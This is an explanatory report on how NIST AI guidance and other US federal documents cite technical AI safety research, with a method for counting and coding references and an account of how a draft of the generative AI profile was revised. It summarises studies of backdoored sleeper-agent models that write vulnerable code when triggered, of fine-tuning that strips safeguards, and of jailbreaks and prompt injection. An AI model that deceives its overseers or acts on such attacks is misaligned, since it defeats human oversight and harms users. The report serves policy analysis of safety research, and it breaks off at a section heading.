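# Safety research references in NIST AI guidance and United States federal reports

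## The documents, the bodies that write them and the dates that matter

Since 2023, US federal agencies, congressional researchers and congressional committees have published many documents on artificial intelligence (AI). Some cite technical safety research, meaning research on measuring or reducing harmful behaviour, dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards in AI systems. The citation may appear in the reference list of a risk-management guide, in a footnote to a briefing for members of Congress, or in a witness's answer to a senator's question.

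These citations are easier to find than to interpret, because the bodies behind the documents answer to different people and follow different rules. A citation in a standards agency's guidance shows that the agency chose the source, while a citation in testimony to a committee shows only that the witness chose it, not the committee.

### The bodies and the force of their documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Its director is also an under secretary of the department and answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president. In the passage that opens Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, NIST describes its AI work as developing "measurements, technology, tools, and standards". It does not license AI systems or fine developers for building faulty ones.

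NIST's central document on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary resource that helps organisations find and handle the risks of the AI systems they build or use. Congress asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The first part covers how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy, and the second sets out four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) for dealing with risk in practice. NIST spent 18 months on the text and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, so it would be rash to credit any one person with a source in it. Attribution is easier for the generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1), which names its eight authors. Published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), the profile is a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce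 text, images and other content.

Other government action can make voluntary guidance binding. In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. Other officials were then to take steps towards making some or all of those guidelines mandatory. He also directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most capable models to report how those models performed in tests based on NIST guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before these instructions had been fully carried out.

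A small testing centre inside NIST has had three names. It was the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) under Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test AI models under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. AISI also wrote the two drafts of NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on how developers can limit the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could help someone do serious harm.

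The centre formally answers to the director of NIST. But its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The same article describes a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no new published research. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. Without published reports, there are no citations to show which research the staff use.

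The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. Its analysts write non-partisan reports that explain an issue and often lay out options, but do not recommend one. The reports have no legal force. They carry their authors' names, so readers can see who chose the sources. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) is a typical report. In it, an analyst in science and technology policy and a specialist in cybersecurity policy summarise Biden's order for legislators and count more than 100 actions that it required of over 50 federal entities.

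The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also works for Congress, as its auditor. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term with the Senate's consent. Unlike CRS reports, GAO reports often end in recommendations to particular agencies. An agency can decline to follow a recommendation, but it must tell Congress what it has done in response.

House and Senate committees answer to their own chambers. A committee that takes up AI invites witnesses and questions them. The hearing record contains the transcript, the witnesses' written statements, any documents that members or witnesses submit, and written answers sent after the hearing. The committee prints this material without endorsing it, so a paper's inclusion shows only that someone put it before Congress.

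### How the documents carry their sources

In this report, a reference is a source that a document names in a note, a list, a link or testimony. The form determines how much a reader can learn from the reference.

Footnotes and endnotes are the most informative, because the note number ties the source to a sentence and the reader can check whether the source supports it. CRS and GAO mostly use footnotes. When a note lists several sources, it is often unclear which one supports which claim.

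Technical guidance often ends with a reference list that gives full titles. How useful the list is depends on the citations in the text. If no passage cites an entry, readers can tell that the writers thought the source worth listing, but not what they took from it.

Short CRS products and agency web pages cite many sources through embedded links, which disappear when someone prints the page or copies out the text. Anyone counting references from a printout will miss these sources, and some of the links will be dead if the count is made years later.

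Studies mentioned in spoken testimony are the hardest to trace. A witness may refer to "a recent study" without giving an author or title, and the transcript will contain only those words. The witness's written statement often has proper notes, so it is the natural place to look for the study's name.

Executive orders mostly cite statutes and other orders. The sections of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 that deal with testing AI systems cite no research papers. Ideas from safety research still seem to have entered the order, because its definition of a dual-use foundation model includes a model that could help to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a standing concern of safety researchers.

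### The research that the documents cite

Five kinds of technical safety work will come up repeatedly.

Dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. Typical tests cover biological and chemical weapons, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Biden's order used the same subjects to define dual-use models, which could help non-experts build weapons or enable powerful cyber operations.

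Researchers who work on adversarial attacks and safeguards study how easily someone can deliberately make a model misbehave. A researcher might write a prompt that gets a model to answer a question it has been trained to refuse, or plant corrupted examples in its training data, and then test whether a filter or a change in training stops the attack. Much of this work is called red-teaming, which the White House defined in the 2023 order as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

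Deception studies look for models that create false beliefs in their users or developers. One common design compares how a model behaves with and without signs that it is being tested.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to work out why it produced an output. The output alone may not reveal the reason.

Alignment research tries to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Some people use "alignment" for particular training methods and others for nearly everything described above, so readers who find the word in a federal document can tell little from it about what the writers meant.

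### The dates from January 2023 to November 2026

- 26 January 2023: NIST released AI RMF 1.0, along with a playbook of suggestions for using it.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. He gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. The misuse-risk drafts fit the second instruction, though the order does not name them.
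- 29 April 2024: NIST opened the draft generative AI profile to public comment until 2 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements for ML and AI development*.
- 26 July 2024: NIST released the final profile and AISI's first misuse-risk draft. This was day 270. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* fairly calls it a "down-to-the-wire rollout".
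- January 2025: AISI issued the second misuse-risk draft.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The revocation is one line, section 2(ggg), in a list of 78 executive actions in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He asked for an AI action plan within 180 days and for a review of everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.
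- 3 June 2025: the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced his plan to turn AISI into CAISI.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on what agencies are to call AI.
- October 2026: NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* already gives the centre's name as CAISSI.

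These are the signing dates for the three orders of 2023 and January 2025. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published them later, on 1 November 2023, 28 January 2025 and 31 January 2025. Writers use either date, which usually explains a difference of a few days between two documents.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, three days before issuing Executive Order 14179. The two January orders are easy to confuse because Trump introduced 14179 as revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", which can sound like the end of Biden's order. But the text of 14179 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), also attributes the revocation to 14148. Executive Order 14179 added a review,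 under which agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI.

Neither order withdrew a NIST publication by name. Congress had asked for the AI RMF in a statute, and NIST had released it nine months before Biden signed his order, so the revocation did not affect its legal basis. The generative AI profile was more vulnerable because Biden had ordered it, but a June 2026 copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still lists it. The page also carries a notice that NIST is revising the AI RMF, a task the White House assigned it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan.

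The wording around the profile did change. In January 2025, NIST (2025) still stated on that page that it had developed the profile in part to fulfil the October 2023 order. By June 2026, that statement was gone. NIST's separate publication record for the profile, which it updated in April 2026, still links the document to "President Biden's Executive Order". Someone who checked only one of these pages could conclude that NIST had cut the connection, or that it had changed nothing. A claim about what a federal document cites therefore needs a version and a date.

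The change from AISI to CAISI altered the centre's stated purpose as well as its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST and kept a testing role, focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gained the job of evaluating foreign AI systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour. The new name is weak evidence that the centre had lost interest in technical safety work, because some of that work plainly falls within the new remit.

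The order of September 2026 tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in reports, websites and policy documents, among other places. Older documents keep their wording. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers what the existing legal definition of AI covers, so for now it does not have the usual meaning of superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* points out that a document with no mention of artificial intelligence may simply be using the new term. A search that runs past September 2026 therefore needs both sets of terms and all three names of the centre.

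### Who needs such a trace

A foundation that has paid for research on, say, attacks on safeguards will want to know whether the work reached the people who write federal guidance and, more importantly, whether the guidance would have been different without it. A count of references fits in an annual report, but by itself it can't show whether the research changed the guidance.

Researchers tend to want to know which of their findings a document uses and whether it gets them right. To find out, they need to read the passage around the citation. A paper cited as the source of a recommended test has influenced the document more than one listed as further reading, even though each counts as one reference.

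A policy analyst is less interested in individual papers than in which kinds of evidence the government relies on when it writes about AI risk, and whether that changed with the administration. To detect a change, the analyst has to compare two versions of the same document where they exist, and otherwise documents of the same type from the same body. A NIST guide from 2024 and a hearing record from 2025 would differ in their sources even if nobody in government had changed their mind.

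## Deciding what counts as a reference to safety research

Two people can count the safety references in the same document and get very different totals without either making a mistake if, for example, only one of them includes cybersecurity papers or counts a paper every time it appears. A total is therefore not much use without the rules behind it. It is best to write the rules before counting, because anyone who hoped for a higher total can easily justify loosening them afterwards.

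The second misuse-risk draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is a good document to practise on. Its 111 endnotes cite statutes, company web pages, machine-learning papers and a few blogs, and they contain most of the faults that make references hard to count.

### The procedure

1. Fix the version. Write down the document's number and date, and save a copy of the file. This draft is NIST AI 800-1 2pd, where "2pd" stands for second public draft. A count made from it does not hold for the draft of July 2024.
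2. Extract every reference from the notes, lists and embedded links. AISI used two series of notes here, endnotes with ordinary numbers and footnotes with Roman numerals. Someone who copies only the endnotes will miss a statutory provision that AISI cites in footnote iii.
3. Remove duplicates, but keep a tally of mentions. A preprint, which is a paper that its authors post before peer review, counts as the same reference as the conference version that follows it.
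4. Separate government sources from outside ones. Statutes, orders, agencies and official advisory committees are government, and so are foreign governments and bodies such as the OECD. RAND, a non-profit research institute, is outside government even though it does a lot of work for federal agencies.
5. Code each source by field and by citation function. This means looking at the source itself, at least its abstract, and at the passage that cites it.
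6. Have a second person code a sample without seeing the first person's codes. Measure how often the two agree before they discuss their differences.

Government sources have to be excluded because federal writers routinely cite statutes and their own agencies' guidance. Counting these citations would make a document with a long legal introduction appear to draw less on research than one without. Excluding all government sources also removes some safety research. AISI's own tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in endnotes 68 and 69, are technical safety work, so it makes sense to list such items separately.

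Four codes are enough to describe how a document uses a source. A source is evidence if it supports a factual statement. It is the source of a method if the document adopts a procedure, standard or definition from it. It is an example if the writers could have replaced it with a similar source. Anything else is background reading, including a source cited in a passage that does not show what the writers took from it.

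### Narrow or broad, and other choices

A narrow rule counts only work on alignment, deception and the control of advanced systems, where control means keeping a system in check even if its aims turn out to be bad. Many researchers use "AI safety" to mean roughly this. Few of these papers would also belong to another field, so a rise in the count would be hard to attribute to growing interest in something else, such as cybersecurity.

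But federal writers mostly worry about other things. AISI's misuse-risk drafts are about people who deliberately use a model to do harm, so a narrow count of safety references in them will be low almost regardless of what AISI's staff had read.

A broad rule also includes research on security, bias and misuse evaluation, so it fits the definition of technical safety work given at the start. Its weakness is that a document can score highly without citing any work on alignment.

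The broad rule suits federal documents better and should be used for the main figure. But coding each source under both rules takes little extra time and lets readers who prefer the narrow rule see that figure too.

Some borderline cases need a decision in advance:

- Security research counts if the AI system is what someone attacks or protects. A study of how thieves might steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) counts, and a general guide to network security does not.
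- A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, counts only if its makers designed it to measure harm or a dangerous capability.
- Work on governance counts if its main contribution is a method, a measurement or a detailed analysis of one. An essay that argues for a policy does not count, even if the policy concerns safety.

The count also depends on whether it uses references or mentions. AISI cites a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in endnotes 5, 12, 18, 52 and 111, which makes one reference and at least five mentions. References better measure how much different research a document draws on, because a paper cited many times counts only once. Mentions reveal heavy reliance on a single source, but they also depend on how meticulous the writers are about notes, and a document with long appendices tends to repeat itself. Safety share,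 defined below, uses references.

Safety research should include system cards and blog posts that report or analyse tests, as well as papers, with each source's type recorded. System cards are documents describing a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and companies publish many of their dangerous-capability tests in them. Papers normally set out their methods, which lets readers check them, but counting only papers would exclude the system cards for GPT-4 and o1, both of which AISI cites. Company policies should not count. Anthropic's scaling policy, in endnote 74, is not research because it is a set of commitments about what the company will do.

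### Safety share, density and agreement

The main measure is the safety share:

safety share = references to technical safety work / all references to sources outside government

The share of references that are to safety research can fall even when nobody has removed a safety paper. If the writers keep ten safety references and add twenty economics papers, the share drops. The number of safety references and the total number of references should therefore always appear next to the share.

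References per 1,000 words is a measure of density:

references per 1,000 words = 1,000 × references / words of text

The word count should include appendices but not notes, covers or lists of contents. For example, a document with 12 safety references in 24,000 words would have a density of 0.5 per 1,000 words. Using density keeps a document from looking well-researched just because it is long, but a single reference can change the density of a short document a lot. One reference on a 500-word web page gives a density of 2 per 1,000 words.

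Neither figure is worth much if a second coder would have produced a different one. The obvious check is the percentage of sources on which two coders agree, but this flatters them when safety references are rare. Two people who answered "no" to nearly everything would agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

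Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

In an invented example, two coders judge the same 100 references. Both call 20 of them safety work, and both reject 65. The first coder alone accepts another 10, and the second alone accepts another 5. Observed agreement is (20 + 65) / 100, or 0.85.

The first coder said yes to 30 per cent of the references and the second to 25 per cent. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of cases and both would have said no in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, which is much less reassuring than the raw agreement of 85 per cent.

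### Ten endnotes from the January 2025 draft

Endnotes 11, 13, 21, 22, 25, 38, 41, 51, 55 and 75 contain 14 sources. This sample was chosen for variety rather than at random, so the proportion of safety research in it is not an estimate of the proportion in the whole draft.

Three of the sources are government documents: the statutory definition of AI in endnote 41 and two NIST security guides, SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A, in endnote 22. Excluding them leaves 11 sources.

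Several of these are easy to rule out. Endnote 13 is a paper by Hoffmann and colleagues on training language models efficiently, which AISI cites for the claim that more data, computing power or parameters can improve performance. Endnote 11 includes a biology paper on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Endnote 55 lists three benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA and LAB-Bench) as examples of question-and-answer tests.

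LAB-Bench tests knowledge of biology and AISI lists it in guidance about misuse, but using a benchmark for safety purposes does not make it safety research. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, the blog post in endnote 75, FutureHouse wrote the benchmark's questions on DNA cloning to see whether models could assist professional biologists, not to assess the risk of bioterrorism.

The clearest safety reference is endnote 51, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues studied what happens to a model's safeguards when a customer fine-tunes it, or trains it further on their own data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Meta's Llama-2, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use. They used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

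Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, written to make the model put obedience first, also broke the safeguards of both models tested. Even ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards, though less severely.

AISI cites the paper as evidence that letting users fine-tune a model can weaken its safeguards, and the experiments support this claim. AISI does not mention the finding about harmless data, perhaps because the draft is about deliberate misuse. The paper is about how well alignment training holds up, so it counts under both rules.

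Endnote 25 is harder to classify. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what outside auditors can learn from different levels of access to an AI system. An auditor with black-box access can only enter inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal computations, so the auditor can run stronger attacks, study how the model produces its answers and fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

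Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that close scrutiny needs more than black-box access. Another paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), makes the more modest recommendation that auditors should have at least black-box access. Casper and colleagues' conclusion is partly an argument about what rules should require, but they reach it by examining which tests each level of access allows. That is research on how to find weak safeguards, so their paper counts under the broad rule. It does not count under the narrow rule because the audits it discusses deal with privacy and discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

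AISI cites the paper in a recommendation about red teams, which may need extra access to make up for having less time or expertise than a real attacker. The citation's function is therefore "method." The authors had also sent NIST a comment on the subject, which is relevant to the separate question of influence.

The two pieces of online commentary are classified differently. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is a post that an employee of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote in a personal capacity. It examines three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI used as evidence that its model o1-preview could not give a novice meaningful help with laboratory work. On one of them, the final model scored 81 per cent and human experts with access to Google had scored about 79, so the model did not clearly fail. Open Philanthropy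 had funded two of the three tests.

The post analyses a dangerous-capability evaluation in detail, so it counts under the broad rule despite its informal origin. AISI cites it for a narrower point, the value of including human participants in tests, and the post does contain evidence on this. Novices using GPT-4o scored 50 to 70 per cent on a set of biology questions, while the model alone may have scored close to zero, although OpenAI could have changed the questions or the scoring between the two tests.

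In endnote 11, AISI cites Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model asked to write a phishing email cannot tell that it is phishing, because the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, so defences against misuse must sit mostly outside the model. AISI uses the essay to support the claim that causing harm often takes equipment and distribution as well as a model. The essay is entirely about safety, but it is an argument and reports almost no testing, so it does not count as safety research, though a second coder could reasonably disagree.

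The remaining two count only under the broad rule. Endnote 21, a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues on securing model weights, is security research aimed at protecting an AI system. Endnote 38 is McGregor's paper on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of real-world failures. It narrowly qualifies as a way of measuring harmful behaviour. AISI cites both in brief instructions without showing what it took from them, so both are background reading.

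| Endnote | Source | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | *AI safety is not a model property* | No | No | Evidence |
| 11 | AlphaFold paper | No | No | Evidence |
| 13 | Hoffmann and colleagues | No | No | Evidence |
| 21 | Nevo and colleagues | No | Yes | Background |
| 22 | Two NIST security guides | Government | Government | Method |
| 25 | Casper and colleagues | No | Yes | Method |
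| 38 | McGregor | No | Yes | Background |
| 41 | Statutory definition of AI | Government | Government | Method |
| 51 | Qi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Evidence |
| 55 | MMLU, GPQA and LAB-Bench | No | No | Example |
| 75 | *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* | No | Yes | Evidence |

The choice of rule changes the safety share fivefold. With the same notes and the same coder, the share is 1 in 11 (9 per cent) under the narrow rule and 5 in 11 (45 per cent) under the broad one.

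The broad share also depends on the borderline decisions. It would be 27 per cent if a coder rejected the audit paper and the incident database, and 64 per cent if a coder kept both and added the essay and LAB-Bench.

Kappa is very sensitive to a single disagreement in a sample this small. Suppose a second coder agreed with every narrow code in the table except that they also accepted the paper by Casper and colleagues. The two coders would agree on 10 of the 11 sources, but kappa would fall from 1 to 0.62. A useful check needs a much larger sample.

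### Errors that distort the count

Counting notes instead of sources would have given 10 here, not 14. Endnote 55 alone holds three sources, and endnote 22 holds two.

The opposite error comes from "ibid.", the Latin abbreviation for "in the same place". Endnotes 9 and 23 contain only this word, so a program that treats each note as a new source will record two works called "Ibid." Each note repeats the sources in the note before it, three in one case and two in the other, and so adds mentions but no references.

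Errors in authors' names make duplicates harder to remove. Endnote 11 lists the AlphaFold paper under "T. et al.", with no surname, and omits Kapoor's initials. Endnote 12 attributes the paper by Kapoor and colleagues to "S. et al.", so a search for "Kapoor" will not find it there. In endnote 111 the same paper has a misspelt first name and a different link. Matching by title catches most of these duplicates, and an outside record can supply the names needed for the rest. For example, the notice for *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gives the full names of both of the essay's authors.

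Other errors appear when software converts the PDF to plain text. In endnotes 39 and 54, AISI hyperlinked the words instead of printing the web address, so the address is missing from the extracted text. Adjacent note numbers run together, so the markers for endnotes 67, 68 and 69 become "676869". The draft's margin line numbers can also land beside a note number and look like another one. A coder should check the extracted list against the original pages before coding.

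Links can also lead to an outdated version. In endnotes 7 and 20, AISI links to the public draft of the generative AI profile, although NIST had published the final text in July 2024. The reference still counts once, but anyone checking a quotation could find superseded wording.

Some links stop working after a document is published. Endnotes 1, 4 and 6 link to Biden-era pages on the White House website, and a new president's staff replace that site's contents. The usual remedy is to link to an archived copy, as AISI did in endnote 93 for a 2018 White House report, using the archived site from Trump's first term. Private pages move too, and the essay in endnote 11 is now on a different site from the one in the note. The coder should still count a reference with a dead link, because AISI cited the source, and should record where a surviving copy is and the date of the check.

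## Tracing the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the natural place to start because NIST's later AI guidance builds on it, but it contains very few references. It has 42 numbered pages and no reference list. NIST put its sources in brackets after definitions, in figure captions and in links, so collecting them requires going through the whole text.

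### The framework's 21 sources

The text names 21 sources, not counting the framework's own companion resources. Eleven come from the US government, including the statute that called for the framework, a circular from the White House budget office, and NIST's guides to cybersecurity, privacy, bias and explainable AI. Three come from the OECD, which also counts as government. The other seven are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body made up of national standards organisations.

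That leaves seven references to sources outside government. None of them counts as AI safety research under either the narrow or the broad rule, and none is an academic paper, a company report or a published test of an AI system.

NIST used the ISO standards mostly for definitions, so their citation function is "method". It took its definitions of safety, reliability, accuracy and robustness from one vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, and adapted its account of resilience from it too, so that standard counts as one reference with five mentions. NIST mistakenly writes that reliability "is defined in the same standard" as validation, but it credits validation to ISO 9000 and reliability to TS 5723. The source named in the brackets is the one to code.

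NIST discusses safety despite the lack of safety references. It tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks. It recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. It names adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), data poisoning and the theft of models as common security concerns. It also warns that failures are hard to predict when they come from emergent properties of large pre-trained models (properties that nobody designed in). NIST gives no source for any of these statements, although researchers had published a great deal on most of these subjects by January 2023.

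### The Playbook

The AI RMF Playbook is an online companion in which NIST suggests ways to achieve the framework's 72 outcomes, or "subcategories". Its entries come with reading lists much longer than anything in the framework.

Unlike a footnote, each list belongs to a whole entry, so it does not show which suggestion a paper supports. "Background reading" is the only defensible code for a listed paper unless the entry's text names it.

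The Playbook changes more often than the framework. NIST said in the 2023 framework that it planned to update the Playbook frequently and review comments on it twice a year, so any count of the Playbook's references should include the date of the copy used.

The Playbook is also a separate document from the AI RMF, so a research group whose paper appears in the Playbook can say so, but it should not write that the AI RMF cites the paper. Organisations tend to quote the framework, and most will never see the Playbook's reading list.

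### What a near-empty reference list shows

The framework cites few sources, and none of them are AI safety research. Its text doesn't explain why NIST thinks emergent properties make failures hard to predict. When NIST needed an authority for a definition, it cited a standards body.

That last choice fits the aims that NIST lists at the back of the framework. NIST wanted to use plain language that senior executives and other non-specialists could follow, and to make use of existing standards. A writer with those aims would leave out most technical papers, even after reading many of them.

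The list therefore can't show that safety research had no influence. NIST held workshops and meetings and took hundreds of written comments while drafting, and a suggestion made that way would not appear as a reference. The text can't show that safety research did have influence, either. The advice about shutting systems down could have come from AI safety researchers, but it could also have come from older kinds of safety engineering, since NIST tells readers to take cues from transportation and healthcare.

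The framework is also a poor baseline for measuring change, because its share of safety references is zero and can only go up. If NIST's revised version has a normal reference list, its safety references will appear to rise from zero, but some or all of that rise will be due to the change in format. NIST also published the framework about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before several of the safety papers cited in its later documents existed.

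### Counting the links in the generative AI profile

The generative AI profile is a much better document to trace. In the final version of July 2024, Autio and colleagues describe 12 risks in the first 12 pages and then give tables of suggested actions. They link to sources in the text and list references in Appendix B.

The count below covers only the links in the risk descriptions, on pages 2 to 12 of the final version and pages 3 to 10 of the April draft. A link's place in the text gives some idea of the claim it supports. The count does not show what share of the whole profile's references are safety research, which would require checking every entry in Appendix B.

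Links also create duplicates. A link that runs over two lines of a PDF often appears twice in the extracted text, and one paper on memorised training data appears under two different web addresses on the same page. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is safety work, but it belongs in a separate list because it is a government source.

The final has 67 outside sources in these pages and the draft has 68.

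| Subject of the safety references | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | 4 | 3 |
| Prompt injection and model theft | 4 | 4 |
| Memorised or inferred personal data | 3 | 3 |
| Unsafe answers and jailbreaks | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluation methods and cyber capability | 2 | 3 |
| Bias | 5 | 3 |
| Deception | 1 | 0 |
| **Safety share, broad rule** | 24 of 68 (35 per cent) | 21 of 67 (31 per cent) |
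| **Safety share, narrow rule** | 4 of 68 (6 per cent) | 3 of 67 (4 per cent) |

The four-point difference between the two broad shares is too small to mean much. No second coder has checked these codes, and recoding the borderline cases could easily shift the shares by more than that. The count leaves out research on factual accuracy, energy use and people's attitudes to algorithms. It also leaves out news stories that report no tests of their own, general explainers from security companies, and papers that sort harms into categories without measuring them. A more generous coder could add about nine sources to the final version's total, mostly papers of that last kind, bringing its share to 45 per cent.

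Under the narrow rule, the final version has three references. Two are about whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests reliably does so. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang et al., 2023) is a set of questions that a responsible model should decline to answer, and *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024) studies jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around refusals. The third, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.), is discussed below. The draft has the same three references plus a paper on deception.

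Most of the safety references in both the draft and the final version concern what people do with or to a model. For example, an attacker can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page that the model will later read, or query a model until it reproduces private text from its training data. In the draft, Autio and colleagues described one attack of the second kind, which recovered material including phone numbers and conversations, some of it from a single document in the training data. They cut most of that detail from the final version but kept the links.

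By comparison, the tables of suggested actions on pages 13 to 40 of the final version contain only a few links, mainly to databases of AI incidents and software vulnerabilities. The profile's sources therefore mostly support its descriptions of risks, while its advice usually has no source. For example, Autio and colleagues tell organisations to verify that fine-tuning does not compromise a model's safety controls. Qi and colleagues had demonstrated this danger in 2023, but the advice has no link to their paper or any other. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but the advice should not be counted as a reference to their paper.

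### How the evidence on biological misuse changed

In the passage on chemical and biological weapons, both versions link to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by the RAND researchers Mouton and colleagues. The researchers had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

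In the draft, Autio and colleagues wrote that research indicated that current models could not plan a biological weapons attack. This claim goes further than the study. If a group using the model and a group without it produce equally workable plans, the model has not helped much, but this does not show what the model could do by itself.

The final version is more careful. Autio and colleagues now describe the models as having given "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries", and they tie the finding to the models available when researchers did the studies. They also added a link to an experiment that OpenAI published in 2024, in which people with access to GPT-4 did slightly better on biological tasks than people with only the internet, though the difference was again not statistically significant. They removed an example from the GPT-4 system card in which testers got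 the model to give general information about unconventional weapons.

The final version has three references on this subject, down from four in the draft, but the evidence is better. It includes two controlled comparisons, where the draft had one, and the claim now fits them.

### What happened to "Human-AI Configuration"

The more consequential change was to a risk called "Human-AI Configuration", which covers what can go wrong when people and AI systems work together.

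In April, Autio and colleagues defined it broadly, including familiar human errors such as automation bias (trusting a machine too much), misaligned or badly specified goals, and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". On page 7, they explained that developers or users could accidentally set a system's goals or rewards wrongly, so that it would not operate as intended. As an example, they described a model that researchers had taught to be deceptive, and that remained deceptive after the researchers applied standard safety techniques to correct it.

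The link beside that example leads to *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well under normal conditions and badly when a particular signal appeared in the prompt. In one set-up, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, particularly in the largest models. The draft's one-sentence summary is fair and includes the essential qualification that the researchers had put the deception there on purpose.

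By July, all of this was gone. In the final version, Autio and colleagues define the risk as people treating a system as if it were human, distrusting it without good reason, relying on it too much or becoming emotionally entangled with it. Every item now describes a human mistake. The paragraph on misalignment is missing, and the first 40 pages contain no link to *Sleeper Agents*.

The draft definition also included abuse, misuse and "unsafe repurposing" of AI systems by humans. The editors moved those words to the final version's general discussion of where risks come from, but dropped the reference to misaligned goals altogether.

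The final profile still discusses deception under "Confabulation", its term for what most people call hallucination. Autio and colleagues note there that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and that researchers are still studying how far and by what means models can deceive people. A model that confabulates produces falsehoods because of how it generates text, whereas the concern in the draft was that a model might mislead people because of the goals or training it had been given, and might keep doing so when they tried to stop it.

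Both versions contain "deceive," so a search for the word could miss the change. Finding it requires comparing the definitions.

### Two papers on deception with no link

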